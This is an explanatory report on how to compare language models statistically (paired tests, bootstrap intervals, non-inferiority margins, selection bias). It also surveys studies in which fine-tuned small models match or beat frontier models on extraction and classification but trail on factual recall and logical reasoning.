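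Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version, which tests only whether a model is worse. That is reasonable for detecting damage from compressing a model. In the example, the one-sided version would give about 4%, making the gap significant. A researcher therefore has to choose the version before seeing the results.

The formulas above don't work for F1, which isn't an average over questions, so researchers often use the paired bootstrap. A program draws 500 questions at random from the 500 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' answers to each question together, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps is the interval.

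*Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) used 20,000 such draws to compare tuned small models with a frontier model. On one measure of recall, the interval was 83.9% to 86.5% for a tuned Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters and 74.3% to 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test sentences.

### When questions come in groups

All these calculations go wrong if the questions are not independent. An extraction test may ask for ten facts from each contract, and a model that misreads a contract will probably get several of them wrong. The researcher then has to treat the contract as the unit, for instance by resampling whole contracts in the bootstrap. The grammar study did this with its batches of five utterances.

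The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) ran 400 cases in each arm of an experiment but counted them as 60 independent cases when judging accuracy. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

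### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The paired interval for the 500 questions includes zero, so a paper could report no significant difference between the models. But the interval also includes a gap of 6 points, and the most likely value is still 3, so readers would be wrong to conclude, as many would, that the small model is as good. With only 50 questions, hardly any gap would reach significance.

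To support a claim that the small model matches, a researcher can use a non-inferiority test. This reverses the burden of proof. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets it out, the test starts from the assumption that the cheaper model is unacceptably worse, and the data have to rule that out. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a short recipe:

- before the test, fix a margin, the largest loss that would still count as "the same";
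- run the test and calculate the interval for the gap;
- claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

With a margin of 2 points, the interval would have to end below 2 to support the claim, but it ends at 6.1. The 90% interval that some researchers use ends at 5.6, which is also too high. Even if the models had scored the same while disagreeing on about as many questions, the interval would have run from −3.2 to 3.2, still beyond the margin.

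So the test was too short to establish a match within 2 points. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of questions such a claim needs. It depends on the margin *m* and the share of questions on which the models disagree, *d*:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*² = 6.18 × 0.13 / 0.02² ≈ 2,010

With about 2,000 questions, the test has an 80% chance of accepting a model that is equal to the one it is compared with, and a 5% risk of accepting one that is 2 points worse. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of questions needed, to about 8,000.

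Singh studies compressed models, which developers often describe as equivalent to the originals. In one experiment, two compressed versions of the same model scored only 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none had stated a margin in advance. A small model and a frontier model will usually disagree on more questions than two versions of one model do, so claims that they match need even longer tests.

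*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* compared Gemma 2 27B, tuned on 500 Japanese clinical notes, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got worked examples in its prompt. The tuned model had an F1 of 0.906 and Claude 0.875. The researchers called the two comparable, with a difference of 0.030 and an interval from −0.035 to 0.140. The tuned model could therefore be 0.035 worse, which is acceptable to a hospital that would tolerate a loss of 0.05 but not to one that would tolerate only 0.02.

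The margin has to be set before the results are in, because anyone who sets it afterwards can make it wide enough to pass. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares a 3-billion-parameter coding model with a 7-billion one, discloses that its 3-point margin was chosen after the results were in. A margin can also be so wide that passing means little. *NOLLI* (2026) allowed 10 points when comparing models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle. McNemar's test found real differences of up to 4.8 points for four models, but the paper still counted the versions as practically equivalent. The small model in the 500-question example would easily pass with a 10-point margin.

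### Repeated runs

Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero doesn't fully prevent this. Kübler and colleagues point out that rounding errors can still change a reply, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is processing. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this variation, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make the score less precise.

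Running the test several times and averaging each question's score works better. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 problems, a gap between two typical models has to reach 11 points to be significant if the scores are treated as independent. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. (Averaging is different from pass@k, which credits a model if any of *k* attempts succeeds and which belongs to a later section.)

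More runs don't replace more questions, though. If a paper runs the same 500 questions five times and reports "85% ± 0.4", the ± 0.4 reflects only the randomness in the answers. The five runs also don't count as 2,500 independent questions. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long software tasks, has a headline set of 55 runs per model, five in each of 11 simulated worlds. Treating them as 55 separate tasks would have made the intervals about half as wide as they should be.

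### Picking the best of many versions

A team that tunes a small model usually makes several versions. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* trained 30, combining five base models, three mixtures of training data and two prompt styles. If a team scores all its versions on the test set and reports only the best one, that version's high score is probably due partly to chance.

In the 500-question example, suppose 30 versions of the small model all have a true accuracy of 85%. Each measured score has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the highest of 30 independent scores is, on average, about 2 standard errors above the true value. The best version would score about 88%, the same as the large model, despite being no more accurate than the other versions. In practice the boost from picking the best version is smaller, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions right. It could easily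 account for a lead of 2 points, but not for the result of *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, whose best model under a billion parameters averaged 0.83 on general texts against 0.69 for GPT-5.4.

Choosing the version on a separate validation set avoids this. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), which describes a system that trains small models for phones, also scored its chosen models on questions that were not used to choose them. Most of the tuned models scored lower on these new questions. On two tasks the untrained models' scores fell just as much, so the new questions for those tasks were simply harder. On five tasks, the tuned models still beat Claude and DeepSeek, each given five worked examples, by 0.024 to 0.342.

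When researchers compare many models at once, some gaps will look significant by chance. They can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a free software package for these tests, to reanalyse the scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so a paired analysis, which needs each model's result on every question, might still show that some of these gaps are significant.

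### Averages over several datasets

The 3-point gap could itself be an average of two opposite results. Suppose 250 of the 500 questions test extraction and 250 test reasoning:

| | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 92% | 90% | −2 |
| Reasoning | 78% | 86% | 8 |
| All 500 questions | 85% | 88% | 3 |

A company that only needs extraction should choose the small model, even though the large one has the higher average. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 400 extraction questions and 100 reasoning questions, and each model's accuracy on each type stayed the same, both would score 89.2% overall. A paper should therefore say whether it pooled all the questions or gave each dataset equal weight.

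An average can also depend mostly on one dataset. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, the tuned models beat GPT-5.4 on literary texts by an average of more than 25 F1 points across two datasets. The lead was about 8 points on the dataset that people labelled, so it must have been more than 40 on the other, which GPT-4o labelled. The 8-point lead is more trustworthy because it was measured against human labels.

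### Testing the frontier model on a subset

A small model on the researcher's own machine can answer a million questions for little more than the cost of electricity. Providers of frontier models charge for every token, so researchers often test these models on only part of the test set. If the large model in the example had answered only 100 of the 500 questions, with the same pattern of results, the paired interval would have been wider, at −4.0 to 10.0 points instead of −0.1 to 6.1.

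Rare cases make this harder. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026) uses a simulated dataset for detecting money laundering. One of its test sets has 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 are illicit, and a language model needs a separate prompt for each transaction. A random sample of 3,753 transactions would contain only four or five illicit ones. A sample with one illicit transaction for every two legitimate ones contains plenty of illicit transactions but distorts the scores. A model that flags everything gets an F1 of 50 (out of 100) on such a sample and 0.25 on the full set.

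They solve this by sampling unevenly and correcting for it afterwards. They keep all 1,251 illicit transactions and the 363 legitimate ones that conventional classifiers found most suspicious, which are the most likely false alarms. From the remaining million or so, they draw 2,139 at random, in three groups sorted by difficulty. They then weight each transaction by one divided by its chance of selection, so the ones they always keep count once and each randomly drawn one counts about 470 times. The compact set is 271 times smaller than the full one, and a second set, built the same way, is 611 times smaller.

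To check the method, Nitarach and colleagues designed the sample with one type of classifier, tested another type on it, and repeated the draw 500 times. The typical error in F1 was between 0.00 and 2.58 points, compared with between 4.44 and 7.41 points when they drew the legitimate transactions evenly.

The confidence intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide, partly because the researchers calculated them very cautiously and partly because of the weights. If a model catches 1,000 of the illicit transactions and wrongly flags 100 of the 363 suspicious ones, its F1 is 85. If it also flags one of the randomly drawn transactions, that mistake counts as 470 false alarms and F1 drops to 71. The method should therefore work best for models that make the same kinds of mistake as the classifiers behind the sample. Nobody has yet checked the method against a language model's results on the full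 set.

The study also shows how scores can mislead when models are tested on different subsets. Seven open-weight models scored a weighted F1 of 0.23 to 0.25 on the compact set, though their prompts didn't mark which transaction to judge. Three commercial-scale models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got different prompts and only 198 cases, 176 of them illicit. Their best F1 was 93.5. The difference between 0.25 and 93.5 is not good evidence of a gap in ability, because a model that flagged every transaction would have scored 0.25 on the first test and 94.1 on the second.

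## On which tasks do trained small models match or beat frontier models?

Trained small models do best when the answer is already in the prompt and they only have to find it, sort it or copy it into a fixed form. On some tasks of this kind, models with less than a billion parameters have beaten recent frontier models. The frontier models in these comparisons often had no worked examples in their prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the small models' lead a better prompt would remove.

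### Why extraction and classification suit small models

Frontier models store far more facts than small ones, but this helps little when the prompt contains the facts needed. For example, a model can copy a postcode out of an address without any stored facts about the town. A fixed set of labels makes the task easier still, because the possible answers are limited and the reply is only a few tokens long, so an early mistake has little chance to spoil the rest.

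Many specialist tasks also depend on conventions that an outsider couldn't guess. *How Small Can You Go?* (Huang, Drietomský and colleagues, 2026) describes one such task at Mastercard, where a model splits the text of a card transaction into fields such as merchant, street and phone number. Under Mastercard's rules, "SQ* WAL-MART #1234" contains an intermediary, "SQ*", and a merchant, "WAL-MART #1234". The store number is part of the merchant's name, but an order number goes in its own field. A model of any size that hasn't been trained on the task will get some of these cases wrong unless the prompt spells out the rules. A prompt rarely covers every case, but thousands of labelled examples come closer to doing so.

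Academic datasets have labeling conventions too. In TACRED, a relation-extraction dataset, the label for a company's founding is "org:founded", while in the Wikidata knowledge base it is "inception". *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* reports that models trained on several datasets at once sometimes gave the Wikidata label for a TACRED sentence, and the scoring program marked it wrong.

In CoNLL04, an extreme case from the same study, the types of the two names (person, organisation and so on) completely determine which of the five relations is correct, so a lookup table with no language model would score 1.000. The best trained models scored above 0.99. GPT-5.4 scored 0.926, presumably because its prompt included the types but did not state the rule.

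### Half a billion parameters against GPT-5.4

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, by Despina Christou and Grigorios Tsoumakas, is among the most detailed comparisons of trained small models with recent frontier models. Its "relation extraction" task is narrower than the term suggests. The prompt marks two names in a passage, and the model only has to classify the relation between them by choosing from a list.

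The nine benchmarks have 92,759 test examples in all. Seven contain general text from news, the web and Wikipedia, and two contain biographies and fiction. Each benchmark has between 4 and 268 relations to choose from. F1 leaves out the "no relation" label, which is the right answer for 79% of TACRED's test examples and would otherwise dominate the score.

Two of the five small models have under a billion parameters and three have about 3 billion. Christou and Tsoumakas used LoRA on 4-bit models to train separate versions of each on general text, literary text and a mixture of the two. Half of the 30 versions had two worked examples in every prompt, and the other half had none. Each training run took up to 22 hours on a single gaming graphics card.

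They also trained RoBERTa, an older kind of model that reads text and picks a label but can't write. The averages on the seven general benchmarks were:

| Model | Trained for the task? | Worked examples in the prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 2 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes | 2 | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) | Yes, on each benchmark separately | 0 | 0.826 |
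| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0 | 0.821 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Yes | 2 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes | 0 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 0.662 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Yes | 0 | 0.527 |

With two worked examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B beat both frontier models on all seven benchmarks. Its lead over the better of the two ranged from about 7 points on CoNLL04 to 22 on REBEL, which has 268 relations. Chance in the choice of test examples can't explain gaps this large. For instance, the 95% interval for Llama-3.2-3B's lead over GPT-5.4 runs from 14.5 to 15.6 points. But Christou and Tsoumakas trained each version only once and warn against reading much into differences of less than 3 points, which a second training run could reverse.

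In the main result, the trained models had two worked examples in the prompt and the frontier models had none. To remove that difference, Christou and Tsoumakas also compared the frontier models with the version of Llama-3.2-3B trained and tested without worked examples. It scored 0.821 and still beat both frontier models on every general benchmark.

Without worked examples, the half-billion-parameter model averaged 0.714, which cut its lead over GPT-5.4 from 13.5 points to about 2, and it lost to GPT-5.4 on three of the seven benchmarks. The smallest model, with 360 million parameters, scored well below both frontier models. The evidence that a trained model beats a zero-shot frontier model on equal prompts is therefore strong at 3 billion parameters but weak below 1 billion.

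Models trained with worked examples also came to depend on them. When Christou and Tsoumakas removed the examples from the prompt at test time, the average for models under a billion parameters fell from 0.778 to 0.373. The same models averaged 0.647 when trained without examples. Anyone who trains a small model with examples therefore has to keep using the same prompt format.

### Where the lead comes from

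RoBERTa, an older classifier with 125 million parameters, beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all nine benchmarks. This suggests that small models' lead comes from training on the task and has little to do with recent progress in small language models. RoBERTa can only choose among the labels it saw in training, so adding a label means training it again. It may be enough for a company whose labels never change.

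Size made surprisingly little difference. The cleanest comparison is between the two Qwen2.5 models, because they belong to the same generation. Going from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters raised F1 by 3.7 points on average, but didn't raise it for the versions trained on general text. The two SmolLM models differ by 13 points, but the larger one is also from a newer generation with better training data, so size can't explain the whole difference.

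Training on more text from the domain didn't help either. Before training Llama-3.2-3B on labelled literary examples, Christou and Tsoumakas trained one copy on about 80 million tokens of unlabelled fiction. Its average score on the two literary benchmarks rose by 0.001. Llama's original training data may already have included many of these books, since they include classics such as *Moby Dick*, but the result fits the idea that the model needs to learn how to label.

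The frontier models' prompt listed the allowed labels and required exactly one. It didn't define the labels or show how the dataset uses them, so the models had very little chance to learn this. GPT-5.4 also ran with reasoning off. On the literary benchmarks, 13% of GPT-5.4's replies weren't on the list, compared with 0.1% for the best trained models.

This comparison is therefore between a tuned small model and a zero-shot large one. A better prompt might shrink the gap a great deal, as it did in the delivery-note task described earlier, but Christou and Tsoumakas didn't try one. The 13.5-point lead is best read as a lead over a large model given a plain request. Some small models still win when the large model is given a better prompt, such as the models for phones in *Mobile AI Factory*.

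### Results that depended on the set-up

Several results in the relation-extraction study depended heavily on how the models were tested. On GIDS, a dataset with only four relations, the frontier models at first seemed to do better, when Christou and Tsoumakas had tested them on a sample of the questions. But on the full test set of 5,663 examples, the two best small models scored 0.84 and 0.88, while the frontier models scored 0.79 and 0.80.

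Christou and Tsoumakas also tested a third frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but left it out of the main comparison because fewer than 11% of its replies on the general benchmarks were valid labels. The set-up probably caused this, since a model this capable should be able to copy a label from a list. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, and the 64-token limit may have cut it off before it reached the label. Leaving it out was the right choice, because including it would have given the small models a large but meaningless win. But this leaves only two frontier models in the main comparison, both running without extended reasoning.

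SmolLM3-3B, a small model that can also reason, failed in much the same way. After training on the mixed data without worked examples, it printed reasoning where the label should have been and scored zero on all nine benchmarks. With reasoning switched off it scored 0.18, while the version with two worked examples scored 0.78. One version of Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.28 because it kept answering with labels from the wrong dataset, while the version with worked examples scored 0.82. A researcher who had trained only one of the failed versions could have concluded that 3-billion-parameter models can't do the task.

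The choice of label list matters as well. GPT-4o labelled the fiction dataset, and it used 90 relations that weren't on the official list of 48. When Christou and Tsoumakas scored only the official relations, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.32 to 0.44, while the best literary model barely moved, from 0.75 to 0.76. About a quarter of the gap on that dataset therefore came from labels that GPT-4o had made up. (A later section returns to tests whose labels come from a model.)

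In the biographical dataset, 23% of the test examples also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing them lowered the scores of the small model and GPT-5.4 by about the same amount, so the lead stayed at about 8 points.

### Merchant names in card transactions

Mastercard's extraction task is closer to ordinary business use. A transaction text is typically 34 characters long, and the model has to return ten fields, leaving blank any that don't apply. Human experts labeled 8,015 texts, of which Huang and colleagues used 6,125 to train models and 1,213 to score them. Mastercard already uses a trained Llama 3.1 8B for this task, and the researchers wanted to find out how small a replacement could be.

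| Model | F1 before training | F1 after training | Texts with all ten fields right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.5 | 87.4 | 73.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 27.1 | 94.8 | 87.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 55.1 | 95.2 | 89.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 75.8 | 96.6 | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained | 69.8 | 96.8 | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, in use | not reported | 97.0 | 92.4% |

(F1 is out of 100. Each row gives the best result among the prompts and training formats that the team tried.)

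Before training, the models' scores were far apart. After training, every model with at least 0.8 billion parameters scored within about 3 points of the system in use. Out of 1,213 texts, the 4-billion-parameter model got nine fewer completely right than that system, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Size still matters among the smallest models, and the last column shows this more clearly than F1 does. The 270-million-parameter model makes at least one mistake in more than a quarter of the texts. Its F1 is 0.98 on US states but only 0.75 on street addresses, where the retrained 8-billion-parameter model scores 0.95.

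Part of the improvement comes from better-formatted output. With one prompt, the untrained Qwen 3.5 4B always produced readable structured data, but only 4% of its replies had exactly the ten fields requested. The untrained Llama often added an eleventh field that repeated the input. After training, at least 95.6% of each model's replies had the right structure.

The scores are slightly inflated because, for nearly every training run, Huang and colleagues saved 12 versions of the model and reported the one that did best on the test set. They acknowledge this and warn that nobody could choose a model this way in practice. A bigger limitation is that they tested no frontier model. Their results show that a trained 4-billion-parameter model can replace a trained 8-billion-parameter one, but a frontier model with the company's full rules in its prompt might do just as well.

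### Wins over models that were not at the frontier

Other studies report small models beating models that are larger but not among the best. For example, in the tool-selection result that *Exstill* cites, a small Qwen3 model beat Llama-4-Maverick, which was no longer a frontier model by October 2026. The task suits small models because choosing a tool from a list is a kind of classification.

*MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) tested language models on Maltese, which has few speakers and little text to train on. It compared three trained models of 126 to 300 million parameters with 55 prompted open-weight models of up to 15 billion. On all nine of the eleven tasks that had training data, the best trained model beat every prompted model that was given no worked examples. Adding one worked example to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it on any of the nine tasks.

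These prompted models were weak baselines, and many had not been trained on Maltese. Training on Maltese mattered more than model size. Among the models with no known training on Maltese, larger ones did no better.

Micallef and Borg also ran a small test of GPT-4o, with 100 examples per task. GPT-4o was clearly worse than the trained 300-million-parameter model at translating English into Maltese, clearly better at turning structured data into sentences, and about level at writing headlines. They couldn't test it on the classification tasks, which should suit small models best, because their scoring method needs the model's probabilities, so the study has no commercial model for comparison on those tasks.

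### How many labelled examples did they need?

In the clearest successes, the inputs were short, the answers were a few tokens long, and the training examples came from the same source as the test. (A later section looks at what happens when they don't.) The number of examples varied enormously:

| Task | Training examples | Result for the trained small models |
|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction | Up to 200,000 | Well ahead of zero-shot GPT-5.4 |
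| Merchant extraction | 6,125 | 4 billion parameters about level with 8 billion |
| Maltese sentiment and topics (three tasks) | 595 to 860 | Ahead of prompted models of up to 15 billion parameters |
| Japanese clinical notes | 500 | Close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with worked examples |

The 200,000 examples cover seven datasets, so a single task needs fewer. Only about 3,900 came from SemEval, where the half-billion-parameter model led GPT-5.4 by 15 points, and about 600 came from CoNLL04. The other datasets may also have helped, since all seven involve the same kind of task.

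Simple extraction and classification therefore seem to need fewer examples than the 10,000 to 100,000 that Belcak and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb. However, the model trained on only 500 examples had 27 billion parameters, and a much smaller one might have needed more examples. None of these results establishes the minimum. Finding it would require training the same model on steadily larger samples until its score levelled off.

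### Where training fell short

Very small models sometimes learn little from data that helps larger ones. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, trained five models on about 870 multiple-choice questions and tested them on 108 others. The questions covered 16 simple skills, such as counting letters or sorting a list. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 27 percentage points, but one with 135 million parameters gained less than 6, or six questions. Before training, that smaller model had scored 30% on the full set, about what guessing would give. It gained little even though many of the test questions must have resembled ones it had trained on, since all the questions came from only 158 templates.

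Open-ended writing is harder for small models than picking a label. *WRAVAL* (2026) tested compressed models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on rewriting text in a given tone, and even the smallest commercial models generally outperformed them. Qwen3-4B came close, and matched or beat Claude Haiku 3.5 at making text witty and adding emojis. Not all of the small models were trained for every tone, so these results are weaker evidence about what training can achieve.

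*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) reports that trained small models nearly caught up with frontier models on one half of its test but stayed far behind on the other. The models read source material, a question and another model's step-by-step reasoning, then had to identify which steps the source material doesn't support and which of four types of error each one contains. Half of the test consists of questions about facts spread over several documents, and the other half consists of logic questions from exams.

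Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 6,915 chains of reasoning and tested them on 437 that people had labelled. These are the F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the two datasets in each half:

| Model | Finding bad steps, documents | Finding bad steps, logic | Naming the error, documents | Naming the error, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 59.2 | 40.0 | 35.1 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 77.3 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 52.9 |
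| Qwen3-4B, trained | 74.3 | 62.8 | 68.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 | 71.0 | 73.1 |

After training, the 4-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.4 at naming error types on both the document and the logic questions. The small models found it harder to detect that a step was wrong. On the document questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model closed 90% of the gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro and finished 2 points behind, but on the logic questions it closed 58% and finished more than 18 points behind.

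Both halves use fixed labels and the same output format, so format alone doesn't explain where small models succeed. A model can check a claim about a document by finding the relevant sentence and comparing the two. To check a step in a logical argument, it has to work out what follows from the premises, because the prompt doesn't state it.

The training labels may also have limited the small models' accuracy. They came from three open-weight models whose labels mostly matched, and two of the three scored only 72 and 75 at finding bad steps in the logic half, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training on human labels might have worked better.

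## Does the gap remain on questions that need expert knowledge or reasoning?

A gap remains on these questions, and it is widest when the answer depends on an obscure fact. In the last test described above, trained small models fell well behind on logical arguments. Many specialist questions also depend on facts that aren't in the prompt, such as how a rare drug interacts with a common one, and small models are weakest at recalling these. They have become much better at reasoning, and giving them documents can make up for some of what they can't recall.

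### How many facts fit into a small model?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much factual information a model can store by training models on invented biographies. They generated the facts at random, so they could calculate how much information each contained. A birth date, for example, was one of 67,200 possible dates, so recording it takes about 16 bits. After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, which means a birth date takes up roughly 8 parameters.

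capacity in bytes = parameters × 2 / 8

By this formula, a model with 3 billion parameters can store at most about 750 megabytes of facts, and one with a trillion parameters about 250 gigabytes.

Real models will usually store less, because the estimate assumes very favourable training. Each fact must appear about 1,000 times, and if it appears only 100 times, the capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter. The biographies were also the only training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the text junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Labelling the useful text with its source, similar to a web address, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

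Quantizing parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but quantizing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Many people run small models in 4-bit form, and at that capacity a 3-billion-parameter model could store at most about 260 megabytes of knowledge. Mixture-of-experts models lost much less capacity. Dense models of the same total size stored about 1.3 times as many facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, at 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, so limited capacity is probably not the only reason small models miss specialist facts. Many of these facts appear in only a few training documents, and the same parameters are also used for grammar and reasoning.

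Tests of real models show a strong link between size and recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026; a different Li) tested 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on up to 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some questions asked when an institution was founded, and others asked for a computer scientist's field and one of their works. Each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about the same amount, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation.

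Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models were not clearly more accurate than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li argues that better training can fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters, but that a model has to store facts such as a founding year because it can't work them out.

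The choice of questions probably makes the link look more consistent than it is. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, so the remaining questions favour stronger models. But Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), which used different questions, also supports the link. Between Qwen3 4B and its successor Qwen3.5 4B, the general ability score rose from 18 to 27, while accuracy on obscure facts went from 12.7% to 12.8%.

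### Wrong answers and refusals

Those accuracy figures come from AA-Omniscience, the recall test mentioned at the start. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in law, health, business and three other fields. Models get no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each reply as correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). Besides accuracy, the test reports two measures:

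hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It isn't the share of all replies that are wrong, but the share of wrong replies among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The published scores give these approximate results per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index |
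|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 |
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (November 2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (September 2026) | 16 | 69 | 15 | −53 |
| MiniCPM5-2B (September 2026) | 8 | 20 | 72 | −12 |

The frontier model in the top row answers about five times as many questions correctly as the 9-billion-parameter model. The true gap is probably wider, because Claude Fable 5.2's result comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, on which most models score lower. This October 2026 version removed questions that were too easy to distinguish between models.

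The index can hide a lack of knowledge because it rewards a model for declining to answer. MiniCPM5-2B beats Qwen3.5 9B by 41 points despite giving half as many right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes this lead to MiniCPM5-2B attempting only 29% of the questions. It got only about 28% of those right.

Declining to answer is still useful where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, and small models can learn to do it. Liquid AI trained LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 8 billion parameters with 1 billion active, by rewarding it for declining questions beyond its knowledge. It was right on 8.7% of the questions and wrong on about 33%, less than half of Qwen3.5 9B's share of wrong answers. A newer model from the same company, LFM3-1.7B, has a hallucination rate of only 8%, meaning that it gives a wrong answer to 8% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly and declines the rest.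 Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply a rate of about 57%, but it fails to answer correctly far less often than the small models do.

The prompt also affects how often models decline to answer. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 factual questions on general subjects such as politics, science and art. When Epoch AI gave models only the questions in its *SimpleQA Verified* evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. An accuracy gap between those two models would partly have reflected how often they tried to answer. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told every model to give its best guess. Among the models it retested, this cut the average share of declined questions from 15% to under 1%.

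Frontier models have become much better at recall. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

### How small models learned to reason

Small models have improved far more at reasoning than at recall, mainly through distillation, which trains them on larger models' written-out solutions, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the small model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming because a program can check the results.

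Developers often combine the two in on-policy distillation, where the small model writes its own attempts and the teacher guides it on those. According to the developer's model card for *MiniCPM5 1B*, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation together raised the 1-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics, code and instruction-following by about 16 points. They also cut the share of replies that hit the length limit by about 29 percentage points, so some of the gain may come from finishing answers the model used to leave incomplete.

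A small model can do well on reasoning problems and still be poor at recalling facts. Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* reports that this 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 51.9% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, while Gemma 4 E4B, with 8 billion parameters, scored 34.3%. But LFM2.5-2.6B's index on AA-Omniscience, which tests recall, was −29.5, so its wrong answers far outnumbered its right ones.

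The larger small models also do well on advanced science questions. Artificial Analysis reports that Qwen3.5 27B scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates average 65%. It matched GPT-5 set to medium reasoning on the firm's general index, but scored −42 on the recall index, compared with −10 for GPT-5. By then GPT-5 was no longer at the frontier, and the best models scored 57 on the general index, 15 points more than either model.

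Small models often need to generate many tokens to reach these scores. Qwen3.5 9B used about 260 million tokens to complete the general index, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 57 million and scored far higher. A strict limit on reply length would therefore probably lower the small model's score more.

### Does better reasoning carry over to specialist work?

Training a model on mathematics and science does not necessarily make it an expert in a technical field. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, tested this in nuclear fusion research. They trained a 49-billion-parameter model (slightly too large to count as small) on about 17 billion tokens of scientific papers, then on about a million worked examples. About 83% of these examples were mathematics and science problems with written-out reasoning, and the rest were about fusion.

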